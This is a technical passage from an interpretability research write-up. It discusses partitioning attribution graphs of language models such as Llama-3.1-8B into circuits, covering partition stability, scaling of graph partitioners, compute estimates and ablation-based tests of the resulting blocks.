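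Aref and colleagues found that 89% of their graphs had a single optimal partition. They conclude that the many competing partitions come from a failure to maximise modularity, and they recommend exact or approximate solvers to those who want to use modularity. Such solvers would not be enough for a language model, even if they could handle the graph, because the best partition on one sample of prompts might be only the second best on another. The two Facebook partitions differ in modularity by less than one part in a million, so a tiny change in the edges could reverse their order. Attribution scores are estimated from a sample of prompts, and another sample would change them by far more than that. Solving the problem exactly is also infeasible at this size, since a program with one variable for each pair of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons would have about 105 billion variables.

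### Agreement between runs

Chip designers can use any partition with a low cut, even if another run produces a different one that is equally good. Some want a program to return the same partition every time because they adjust it by hand afterwards, and Mt-KaHyPar has a deterministic mode for this. But this mode only guarantees a repeatable result, and very different partitions with the same cut may still exist.

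These alternatives are a problem for interpretability. Saying that 40 neurons form a circuit is a claim about the model, but if another random seed gives the same cut value and puts half of those neurons in other blocks, the claim depends on the seed. The benchmarks above don't show how often this happens, because they compare cut values and not which nodes are grouped together.

Partitioning the same graph with 20 seeds and computing the AMI for all 190 pairs of results would show how much the partition depends on the seed. Testing the effect of the data requires building the graph from different sets of prompts. Leaving out a random tenth of the prompts each time would disturb the graph less than splitting them in half, which is simpler but would remove many connections in rare circuits. In the co-occurrence graph of Shilov and colleagues, two neurons need at least five joint appearances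 to have an edge, so a pair with eight in the full sample would lose its edge in at least one half.

A single AMI for the whole model can be high because most neurons stay in the same blocks, even if a few circuits of interest are divided differently in every run. Element-centric similarity, which Aref and Mostajabdaveh also used, compares which nodes share a block with a given node in each partition. Researchers can calculate it separately for every unit to see which parts of the partition are stable.

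A low AMI can also make partitions seem more contradictory than they are. In a network of US states, with an edge for each shared land border, Aref and colleagues found two optimal partitions with an AMI of only 0.34. One simply combined five communities of the other. If two maps of a language model differed in this way, one would be less detailed, but it would still keep together the units that the other grouped together.

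Consensus clustering uses the differences between runs to find the stable groups. For each pair of units, it records the share of runs in which both are in the same block. It then uses these shares as the edge weights of a new graph, removes the weak edges, and partitions that graph. Keeping only pairs that are together in every run would be too strict. If a unit has a 2% chance of landing in the wrong block in each run, it has only a 36% chance of being in the right block in all of 50 runs. A threshold of 90% would keep nearly all such units.

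A consensus of partitions is useful only if some groups of nodes are stable across them. Riolo and Newman proposed that different partitions of a network are mostly different arrangements of the same building blocks, groups of nodes that usually stay together. But Aref and Mostajabdaveh found that in the Facebook network these blocks would have to be very small, some with only one node. If the same were true of a language model, the consensus would contain few groups large enough to be circuits.

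Agreement between partitions alone doesn't show that the blocks are circuits either. If the graph favours a split by layer order, every seed and every sample of prompts may produce that split, giving an AMI close to 1.

### Does a smaller cut give more faithful circuits?

In chip design, the cut is closely related to cost, and Acikalin and Caskurlu state that even a small improvement can save millions of dollars. In a language model, the cut is only a proxy for faithfulness. No cut benchmark shows that a cut a few per cent smaller gives more faithful blocks. The benchmarks consist of chips, matrices, logical formulas and networks such as web graphs, and none includes an ablation test.

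The closest evidence comes from artificial graphs with built-in communities. Aref and Mostajabdaveh cite a study of Bayan in which exact maximisation of modularity recovered such communities more accurately than 30 other methods. Better optimisation can therefore help when a graph contains the kind of groups the objective rewards. But exact maximisation is possible only on small graphs, and it is much easier to check whether a method has recovered a built-in community than whether it has identified a mechanism in a language model.

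Errors in the edge weights could cancel the benefit of a smaller cut. In the ablation tests by Ameisen and colleagues, attribution predicted the measured effects only roughly. If the weights are this imprecise, a partitioner that lowers the cut by another 3% may only be fitting the errors. The computing time would probably be better used on more prompts and seeds. On the hypergraph benchmarks, the fast setting of Mt-KaHyPar could complete about 55 runs on ten threads in the time KaHyPar needs for one.

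Researchers could test directly whether smaller cuts give more faithful blocks by partitioning one attribution graph with several programs or settings and ablating the blocks from each partition. The partitions would need similar numbers and sizes of blocks, because both affect the cut and the results of ablation. If smaller cuts did not give more faithful blocks, there would be little reason to use a slower solver.

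## Could it run on a frontier-scale model?

Partitioning would probably be feasible at this scale, since existing programs can divide graphs with a trillion edges in minutes, which is enough for a well-chosen graph of a very large language model. Building that graph and testing the blocks would take far more computing time, because both involve running the model many times.

### A trillion edges on one machine

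Salwasser and colleagues ran TeraPart, their multilevel program for ordinary graphs, on a machine with 96 processor cores and 1.5 TiB of memory. It divided a graph with 1.01 trillion edges into 30,000 blocks in 467 seconds, using 886 GiB. Another graph, with 1.10 trillion edges, took 663 seconds and 1.46 TiB. A distributed version divided a graph with 2⁴⁴ edges, about 17.6 trillion, in just under ten minutes on 128 machines with 256 GiB each.

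In the usual format, a trillion-edge graph takes about 15 TiB, so TeraPart has to compress it. The program sorts each node's neighbours by number and stores the first number and then the differences between consecutive ones. Neighbours 5,000,000, 5,000,007 and 5,000,012 become 5,000,000, 7 and 5, and a small number needs one byte instead of eight. For a run of consecutive neighbours, it stores only the first number and the length of the run. This compression made five large web graphs between 5 and 11 times smaller.

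TeraPart also needs less working memory during coarsening, when label propagation moves each node into the cluster to which it is most strongly connected. To find that cluster, the program adds up the node's edge weights to each neighbouring cluster. An earlier version kept these totals in a separate array for each core, with one entry for every node in the graph. TeraPart splits the work into two phases. In the first, each core uses a small table, which is enough for most nodes. The program leaves nodes whose neighbours belong to 10,000 or more clusters for the second phase. All the cores then work on one node at a time and share a single large array. On one web graph, this reduced the working memory for clustering from 84.5 GiB to 2.8 GiB.

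Fiduccia–Mattheyses refinement needs a table of how strongly each node connects to each block. For 30 million nodes and 10,000 blocks, a full table has 300 billion entries. TeraPart stores entries only for the blocks where a node has neighbours, which is at most 3 billion entries if each node has 100 edges. The trillion-edge runs did not need this table because they refined with label propagation.

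These results don't carry over directly to language models. The largest graphs were synthetic, with an average of 256 edges per node, and they were easy to divide. The two partitions at the trillion-edge scale cut 0.45% and 1.48% of the edges. The largest real graph, of links between web pages, had 112 billion edges and took 191 seconds to partition. No run used more than 30,000 blocks. Dividing 30 million units into that many blocks would put an average of 1,000 units in each.

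An attribution graph would also compress less well. In a web graph, pages of the same site often have consecutive numbers, so many links lead to nearby numbers, but neurons have no such natural order. If a unit has 100 neighbours spread over 30 million possible numbers, the average difference between successive neighbours' numbers is 300,000, which takes three bytes to store. Each edge also needs a weight, which the largest test graphs didn't have. A four-byte weight brings the total to seven bytes, or 14 per edge because each edge is stored at both ends. The same machine could then hold about 100 billion edges instead of a trillion.

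### How many edges would a language model have?

The 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. A graph with an edge for every pair might barely fit on TeraPart's machine. The neighbour lists would take almost no space, since each would be one long run of consecutive numbers, but the weights would take about 840 GB.

Larger sets of units make the complete graph impossible to store. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so it has about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, 26 times the number of edges in TeraPart's largest graph. The weights alone would take 3.6 petabytes, about 100 times the combined memory of the 128 machines.

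Even 2⁴⁴ edges would be a problem with so few nodes, because each feature would have more than a million neighbours. Coarsening starts with every node in its own cluster, so nearly every node would exceed the limit of 10,000 neighbouring clusters. TeraPart would have to process almost the whole graph one node at a time.

Most pairs of features never occur together. In the Haiku dictionary, an average of 235 features are active on each token, which makes about 27,500 pairs. Ten million tokens can produce at most about 275 billion different pairs, or 0.06% of all possible ones. The true number would be lower because common pairs recur.

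Existing feature graphs are much smaller than this. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* uses one million tokens to build a separate graph for each layer of two small Gemma 3 models. Each layer has 16,384 features, so connecting every pair would take only 134 million edges.

### Keeping the strongest connections

The simplest way to shrink a graph is to keep a fixed number of connections per unit. With 100 connections per unit, Llama's neurons would have at most 46 million edges and Haiku's features at most 3 billion, which would take about 42 GB. With 1,000 per feature, Haiku's total would be 30 billion. TeraPart divided a web graph of 42 billion edges in 56 seconds.

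Researchers can find the strongest connections without storing the full graph. A program can compute the virtual weights for one neuron, keep the largest 100 and discard the rest before moving to the next neuron. Computing the virtual weights between all of Llama's neurons takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or a few seconds on an H100 GPU. Interference makes virtual weights a poor measure on their own, but the same method works for any score that a program can compute one unit at a time.

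The discarded connections may carry most of the total weight. Suppose a neuron has 100 connections of weight 1, all inside its block, and 100,000 of weight 0.01, nearly all to other blocks. The reduced graph keeps only the first 100, so the neuron appears to have no outside connections even though about 91% of its connection weight leaves the block. One should therefore measure the cut of the final blocks on the full set of connections. This is possible even when the full graph doesn't fit in memory, because a program can read the edges one at a time and add each edge's weight to a running total for the blocks it joins.

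Hubs complicate the rule because a hub may be among the 100 strongest connections of a million other units. If an edge stays when it is in the top 100 for either of its units, the hub keeps a million edges. If it must be in the top 100 for both, the hub loses nearly all of them.

Random sampling preserves the total weight better. One could keep each weak connection with a probability of one in 1,000 and multiply its weight by 1,000. In the example, about 100 weak connections would remain, each with a weight of 10, so their total would still be about 1,000. But each would then have ten times the weight of a strong connection, and the partitioner might put the neuron in the wrong block as a result. These errors tend to cancel out in a large block, but not in a circuit of six neurons.

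A partitioner can also remove edges as it coarsens the graph. Coarsening always reduces the number of nodes, but if most edges run between clusters, the number of edges may barely fall, and every level then takes nearly as long as the first. Gottesbüren, Maas and Rosch (2025), in *Linear-Time Multilevel Graph Partitioning via Edge Sparsification*, prevent this by removing enough edges after coarsening. If each level has at most half as many edges as the one before, all levels together have at most twice as many as the original graph, so the running time grows in proportion to the graph's size. They also show that graphs with low modularity are the most likely to be slow without this step. A language model that divides clearly into circuits should therefore be faster to partition than one that doesn't.

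*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports an O(n² log n) running time, which is not an advance by that standard. The paper's proof compares this only with the time needed to try every subset of n units. In the experiments, the method was much faster than ACDC, which tests connections one by one. But removing the hierarchy, which is supposed to make the method fast, cut its running time to 30% of what it had been.

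### Hypergraphs and GPUs

A hypergraph's size is usually measured in pins, which count each node once for every hyperedge it belongs to. A hyperDAG of Llama's neurons that includes every possible reader has about 102 billion pins. Gottesbüren and colleagues tested Mt-KaHyPar on graphs and hypergraphs with at most 2 billion edges or pins, about a fiftieth of that. With 100 readers per neuron, the hyperDAG has 46 million pins, well within the tested range. A hyperDAG of 30 million features with 100 readers each has 3 billion pins, somewhat beyond that range.

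GPUs could make hypergraph partitioning faster, although researchers have so far tested them on smaller instances. *Hypergraph Partitioning on GPU with Distinct Incident Hyperedges and Size Constraints* (Ronzani and Silvano, 2026) reports results for up to 577 million pins, whereas earlier GPU programs had not gone beyond 10 million. On enlarged chip-design hypergraphs, the paper's program was on average five times as fast as Mt-KaHyPar running on 16 processor threads, though it produced a cut about 5% larger for two blocks.

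The main test cases were neural networks. Each hyperedge joined a neuron to the neurons that receive its signal, as in a hyperDAG. The aim was to fit the networks onto special hardware, not to find circuits. Each core of that hardware can hold a limited number of neurons and incoming signals, so the program limits both the number of neurons in a block and the number of different hyperedges that enter it. It doesn't need the number of blocks in advance.

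A limit on incoming signals would also be useful for circuit discovery, because a block with few inputs is easier to study separately. But the limits in these experiments were far too loose for that. For the largest networks, a block could have 4,096 neurons and 65,536 incoming hyperedges. The limit also counts every signal equally, so a thousand negligible inputs count for more than one strong input.

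Large hyperedges slow the program down even when the pins fit in memory. To choose a partner for a node, the program goes through all the node's hyperedges and all the nodes in each. If every node belongs to 100 hyperedges of 100 nodes, this takes about 10,000 steps per node. With 1,000 hyperedges of 1,000 nodes, it takes about a million.

### Building the graph

The compute needed to build the graph depends mainly on the number of passes through the model. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for every token. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not weights takes about two more. By Ameisen and colleagues' estimate, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice.

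The table applies these figures to Llama and to a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, all of them active on every token. Its estimates use 100 tokens per prompt and exclude overheads such as communication between GPUs.

| Step | Llama-3.1-8B | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Score all neurons on 10 million prompts | 18 GPU-hours | 2,200 GPU-hours |
| Measure direct influence on 150 neurons per prompt | 1,300 GPU-hours | 170,000 GPU-hours |
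| Test 10,000 blocks on 8,000 prompts each, ablating at the last token | 0.7 GPU-hours | 90 GPU-hours |
| The same tests, ablating at every token | 70 GPU-hours | 8,800 GPU-hours |

The first row is for the co-occurrence graph of Shilov and colleagues. Selecting five neurons from each of 30 layers gives 150 neurons and 11,175 pairs per prompt, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ pair counts over all ten million prompts. The lists of selected neurons take up only about 6 GB, so researchers can store them and recount with different thresholds without rerunning the model.

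The number of prompts also limits the size of the graph. Since Shilov and colleagues require two neurons to appear together at least five times to form an edge, 1.1 × 10¹¹ counts can produce at most 22 billion edges, however many neurons the model has. A model with 120 layers would have 600 selected neurons per prompt and at most 360 billion edges. That would be too many for one machine, but the graph would reach this limit only if every pair appeared together exactly five times.

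A larger model may need more prompts, though. If two neurons are important together on one prompt in two million, ten million prompts would include about five examples. The search would probably miss connections that are much rarer. If a model with 125 times as many parameters also needed 125 times as many prompts, scoring would take about 15,600 times as much compute, or roughly 280,000 GPU-hours.

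One backward pass from the prediction gives the scores of neurons at every position, so including earlier tokens requires no extra passes. But it requires much more counting. Selecting 150 neurons at each of 100 positions makes 15,000 selections per prompt, with about 112 million pairs, and raises the total from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵. One could avoid this by taking each neuron's highest score at any position and again selecting only 150 per prompt, but this loses where in the text each neuron mattered.

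With 100,000 tokens per prompt instead of 100, scoring ten million prompts on the trillion-parameter model would take at least 2.2 million GPU-hours. Attention would add to this because the compute it needs grows with the square of the prompt's length. A search limited to short prompts would need much less compute but would miss circuits that are active only in long conversations or tasks.

Direct influence takes more compute because each target neuron needs its own backward pass, so 150 targets require 150 passes per prompt instead of one. Features take even more, since a 100-token prompt with 235 active features per token has 23,500 possible targets. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes reduce the work by starting at the output and computing connections only for the most influential features. They then prune each graph, which typically keeps about one in 500 edges and often leaves tens of thousands.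 Ten million such graphs would still contain hundreds of billions of entries to average. Pruning each prompt separately would also remove connections that are always weak but appear on nearly every prompt, and whose total could therefore be large.

The features need to be trained first. For the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a dictionary of 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 GPU-hours. That is more than it would take to score a trillion-parameter model's neurons on ten million short prompts. Their largest Haiku dictionary had six times as many features and about five times as many training tokens. Even if Haiku were no deeper or wider than that Gemma model, its dictionary would have taken roughly 120,000 GPU-hours at the same rate. If neurons work as well as features, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb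 agreement, researchers could skip this training.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Attribution takes less compute in these models because only the chosen experts have to run. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. By the same arithmetic, scoring its neurons on ten million prompts would take about 7 GPU-hours, less than half the time needed for Llama.

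The number of neurons can still be very large. A model with 60 layers, 256 experts per layer and 2,048 neurons per expert has 31 million neurons, about as many units as the Haiku dictionary. With 100 connections each, they would form a graph with about 3 billion edges.

Routing can also produce misleading edges in a co-occurrence graph. Suppose a router chooses a particular expert on one token in 16, and two neurons in that expert are each important on one token in 1,000. By the usual calculation, they should be important together on 10 of ten million tokens. But neither can be important unless the router chooses their expert, which it does on 625,000 of those tokens. Each neuron is important on 1.6% of these, so the two will be important together about 160 times even if they are otherwise unrelated. The z-score is then about 47, far above Shilov and colleagues' threshold of 8.

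Nearly every pair of neurons in the expert could get an edge in this way, and the partition would mostly reproduce the known division into experts. Computing the expected count only over tokens routed to both neurons' experts avoids this. In the example, the expected count is then 160, so the z-score is about zero.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts can't substitute for circuits, because each expert lies within a single layer and a circuit may use neurons from several. A circuit may also involve the routers, since a neuron in an early layer can affect the output by changing which experts run later. The graph should therefore include the routers as nodes. Researchers would need ablation to measure some of the routers' effects, because gradients through the chosen experts can't show what an unchosen one would have done.

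### Testing the blocks

Ablation can take little compute if it changes only the last token, because everything the model computed for earlier tokens stays the same. Researchers can store those results and rerun only the final position. For prompts of 100 tokens, this reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 100, as the last two rows of the table show. Testing circuits that use several positions saves less, because it requires ablating neurons at earlier tokens too.

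The table includes one ablation for each block and prompt, but a thorough test may need many more. Shilov and colleagues tested every run of consecutive entries in a group's list of layers, with three kinds of ablation for each run. A group with neurons in 12 layers has 78 such runs, so a full test takes up to 234 ablations per prompt. To limit the tests, they tested each group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons had ranked in the top five in its layer.

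The compute required also grows with the number of blocks. If blocks contain 46 units on average, as they do when Llama's neurons are divided into 10,000 blocks, then 30 million units make about 650,000 blocks. Testing each block once on 8,000 prompts in the trillion-parameter model would take about 5,700 GPU-hours with ablation at the last token, and about 570,000 with ablation at every token.

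## How can ablation test a partition?

If the cut between blocks is small, each block should be able to work without signals from the others. Ablation can test this, and it can also show whether a block matters to the model's output.

### Three tests for one block

Shilov and colleagues test each group of neurons C on one prompt x and one set of layers S at a time. They run the model normally, which gives a distribution p over the next token, and then run it three more times with some MLP neurons set to zero at the last token:

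Necessity = D(p ‖ p without C)

Sufficiency = D(p ‖ p with only C left in S)

Layer necessity = D(p ‖ p with S emptied)

D is the KL divergence, Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)) over all possible next tokens t. The attention heads and the other layers stay active throughout. When the researchers empty the layers or keep only the block, they leave active any of the 17 neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all prompts. A block passes on a prompt if necessity and layer necessity are both at least 0.7 and sufficiency is at most 0.2. A low sufficiency value is good because it means the block alone preserves the prediction.

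These thresholds are less strict than they may seem. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the divergence reaches 0.2 when the first probability falls to 0.44, and 0.7 when it falls to 0.20. A block can therefore pass the sufficiency test even if the model's top prediction changes.

The sufficiency test would mean little without layer necessity. On many prompts, the MLPs of a given layer contribute almost nothing to the prediction. If emptying two layers gives a divergence of only 0.05, keeping three random neurons in them will also give about 0.05, and the three will look sufficient. The necessity test doesn't exclude every such case, because a block may balance other neurons in the same layers. Removing the block alone can then do great damage, while removing the block and those neurons together does little.

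Arora and colleagues build the same safeguard into a single ratio,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a score such as the preference for the right verb, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The denominator plays the part of layer necessity. When it is close to zero, the ratio becomes erratic, and the prompts can't tell a good circuit from a bad one.

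### The six neurons for "an"

The group that makes Llama-3.1-8B predict a word starting with a vowel after "an" has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It passed all three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the group does little else, but it doesn't show how often the model uses the group after "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group was active on them. On these prompts, the model's top prediction had an average probability of 0.57.

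| Ablated in the six layers | Test | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six neurons | Necessity | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All neurons except four always-active ones | Layer necessity | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All neurons except the six and the same four | Sufficiency | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The six neurons pass comfortably, since removing them does more damage than emptying all six layers. One plausible explanation is that other neurons in these layers promote words regardless of the article, and the six normally outweigh them, whereas emptying the layers removes both. On a few prompts, such as "to give you an", removing the six has almost no effect, presumably because the rest of the model can complete a common expression without them.

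Shilov and colleagues then tried every subset of the group's six neurons, 64 in all, on 100 prompts where the full group had passed the tests. For each subset, they kept those neurons and the always-active ones and ablated the rest of the six layers.

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
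| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it while the other five are present changes little. Several of the neurons push the prediction in the same direction, and a few of them are enough, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit might return two of the six and miss the other four.

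Some groups have no spare members. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A good score for a block therefore doesn't show how much each member matters.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe such patterns as logic gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. In an OR gate, one active input is enough, so removing only one of two inputs changes nothing. In an AND gate, removing either input breaks the result. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. Starting from the intact model and removing inputs reveals AND gates but hides OR gates. Starting with every input ablated and restoring them one at a time does the reverse, and doing both identifies all three gate types. The "an" neurons behave largely like an OR gate. Restoring the layer-14 neuron to an empty group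 lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full group has almost no effect.

### What to put in a unit's place

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with another value, and zero is only one choice. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a closely matched prompt that lacks the information of interest, as ACDC does with its corrupted prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, found by gradient descent.

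Li and Janson base their argument on the difference between deleting information and "spoofing" it. Suppose a unit's activation encodes that a sentence is about Mary. Deleting that information leaves later layers without it. Replacing the activation with one from a sentence about John may instead cause later layers to use the wrong name, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The resulting damage then overstates how much the model needed the unit. A constant contains no information about the current prompt, so if one constant does less damage than another, Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing.

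They measured this in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. At these ratios, a component with a loss of 0.10 under optimal ablation would have a loss of 0.90 under zero ablation, 0.56 under resample ablation and 0.30 under mean ablation. With Shilov and colleagues' threshold of 0.7, the component would count as necessary only under zero ablation.

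The choice of ablation method can also change how good a whole circuit looks. Other researchers had found a circuit for these sentences by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found one, which therefore looked nearly as good as possible. Under the other three methods Li and Janson compared, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-found one.

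Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same hand-found circuit in more ways. Its discoverers had used mean ablation of whole components and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's preference for the right name. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. Other reasonable settings gave scores below zero. Even with fixed settings and a good average, scores could vary widely between prompts.

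Ablation methods disagree partly because they test different things. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task. A global search has less of this ambiguity, because very little stays constant across a broad sample of text.

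*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that on two tasks, replacing the whole model's activations with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the known circuit's. This did not happen when activations were replaced with zeros. Spoofing could explain the effect, since replacing only the circuit's activations makes the model combine information from two conflicting prompts.

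The choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less in newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and found that performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the damage from the two methods, compared across grammatical phenomena, had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five model families, including Llama, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five families, average activations were close to zero, so the two methods did nearly the same thing. For neuron circuits in several small models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found correlations of 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the attribution method, and reached the same conclusions with either kind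 of ablation.

It would therefore be reasonable to ablate every block of a partition twice, replacing its activations once with zeros and once with their averages, and to treat a block as uncertain if the two tests lead to different conclusions. Optimal ablation would suit the uncertain blocks, but it is harder to apply to thousands of blocks because the best constants depend on what else is ablated, so each ablated set needs a separate optimisation.

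Skipping a test is unsafe even when an experiment uses two kinds of ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that a comparison set of attention heads preserved much of a Llama model's accuracy when every other head was set to zero, but removing that set did far less damage than removing the discovered circuit. A set of heads can perform well alone because other heads duplicate its work, or because competing heads have been removed.

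### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can compensate for an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of attention layer 18 in a seven-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer than it had in the intact model. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the top prediction, also reduced it less.

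Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this as

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect.

A logit is the score that the model converts into a token's probability. A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit without going through other components. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

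Some self-repair needs no backup component. Before the final layer computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the total logit is 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, they add about 0.3, which offsets most of the 0.5 lost with the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. How often it occurs depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the remaining contributions grew in 90.7% of cases under resampling, 98.8% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

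*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components already counteract the ablated one in the intact model, rather than becoming active as backups after damage, as is usually assumed. It also argues that zero and mean ablation produce different responses because they change the component by different amounts. On either account, a low necessity score shows only that the model can manage without a block, not that the block does nothing.

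Removing several components together can expose the backups. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads do most of the copying in the sentences with two names, and earlier research had identified eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model. This ranking scored 0.60 at separating the backups from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

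Self-repair also affects the sufficiency test. In the "an" experiment, layers 15 to 31 could have corrected errors caused by keeping only ten neurons in the six layers below. The layer necessity test partly checks for this, because the same later layers were working when the researchers removed every neuron from those six layers, and they did not repair the prediction.

### Cutting between the blocks

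Every block could pass these tests even if the partition described the model poorly. When Shilov and colleagues test a group, everything outside the chosen layers keeps running and can send signals to the group. Testing a partition's boundaries requires ablating the connections between blocks while leaving every unit in place.

Miller and colleagues describe the basic operation. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating an edge changes what only one receiver gets. For a partition, every unit in block B would read its own version of the residual stream,

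x_B = e + Σ_{i in B} h_i u_i + Σ_{i not in B} ā_i u_i,

where e is the token's embedding (the vector the stream starts with), h_i is the activation of unit i, u_i is the vector it writes to the stream, and ā_i is its average activation. The sums run over earlier layers only. Attention heads would work the same way, with their output vectors in place of h_i u_i. The final prediction would use the actual output of every unit. Each block could then affect the prediction directly, but no block would receive prompt-specific signals from another. The KL divergence from the intact model measures what the partition loses.

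In the eight-node example, the natural split silences only the signal from e to f, while the best 4/4 split for ordinary edges silences all four signals into e. If the edge weights are accurate, the natural split should do less damage. For Llama, the program would need one stream per block. With 10,000 blocks and 4,096 numbers in each stream, it would store about 41 million numbers per token, or 8 GB for a 100-token prompt at two bytes per number. Each neuron would still run only once, so a single pass could test all the boundaries together.

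The edge weights have to match the type of ablation. Gradient attribution, h_i × ∂h_j/∂h_i, estimates the effect of setting h_i to zero. If the test replaces h_i with its average ā_i, the weight should be (h_i − ā_i) × ∂h_j/∂h_i. Otherwise, a unit whose activation is always 5 could add a lot to the cut, although replacing its activation with the average changes nothing.

Silencing every boundary at once may well ruin any model's predictions. With 10,000 blocks of equal size, 99.99% of pairs of units lie in different blocks, and small errors can accumulate over 32 layers. A gentler version isolates one block, or a random tenth of them, and lets the other units read the ordinary stream. Isolating single blocks also tests the cut directly, because blocks with little incoming weight should change least. If the measured changes don't follow the predicted ones, minimising the cut has little to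 do with finding independent parts of the model. If isolation badly damages blocks that passed the earlier tests, they may still be useful components, but they depend on one another too much to be separate circuits.

No published study appears to have applied this test to a partition of a language model.

### Blocks in combination

Two blocks can also interact without any direct connection, because their outputs meet in the final prediction. Let f be the fall in the log-probability of the model's top token after an ablation. The interaction between blocks A and B is

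I(A, B) = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B).

If the blocks are backups for each other, removing only one may not reduce performance, while removing both reduces it by 3, so I = 3. If A passes a result to B and both are needed, removing A, B or both reduces performance by 3, so I = −3. A partition with few interactions would be easier to understand because researchers could study its blocks separately.

With 10,000 blocks there are about 50 million pairs, but only a small fraction of them matter on any one prompt. The five most important neurons in each of 30 layers belong to at most 150 blocks. If each of 500 trials removes a random 30 of these blocks, every pair will be removed together in about 19 trials. The estimates for each pair will be noisy because those trials also remove 28 other blocks. Researchers could use them to choose which pairs to study further, then measure I for those pairs directly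 on new prompts.

Finally, ablating a block should damage its own behaviour more than others. Checking this requires several tasks, because a block containing something that nearly every task needs would look necessary in any test confined to one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. For circuits of neurons, the difference in accuracy was 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. For circuits of whole heads and MLP layers, it was only 0.7 or 5.4 points.

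### Chance results among thousands of blocks

Some random groups of neurons will pass the tests, especially if they include an influential neuron or the researchers try many sets of layers for each group. Shilov and colleagues therefore shuffled the neurons in each layer among the groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same, and ran the same tests on the shuffled groups. Random neurons from anywhere in the model would be a weaker control, because ablations in different layers can have very different effects.

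To judge individual blocks, one could repeat the shuffle 199 times and record how often each block and its shuffled versions pass. A block that is no better than its shuffled versions has a 1 in 200 chance of beating all of them. If none of 10,000 blocks were better than random, about 50 would still beat all their shuffled versions.

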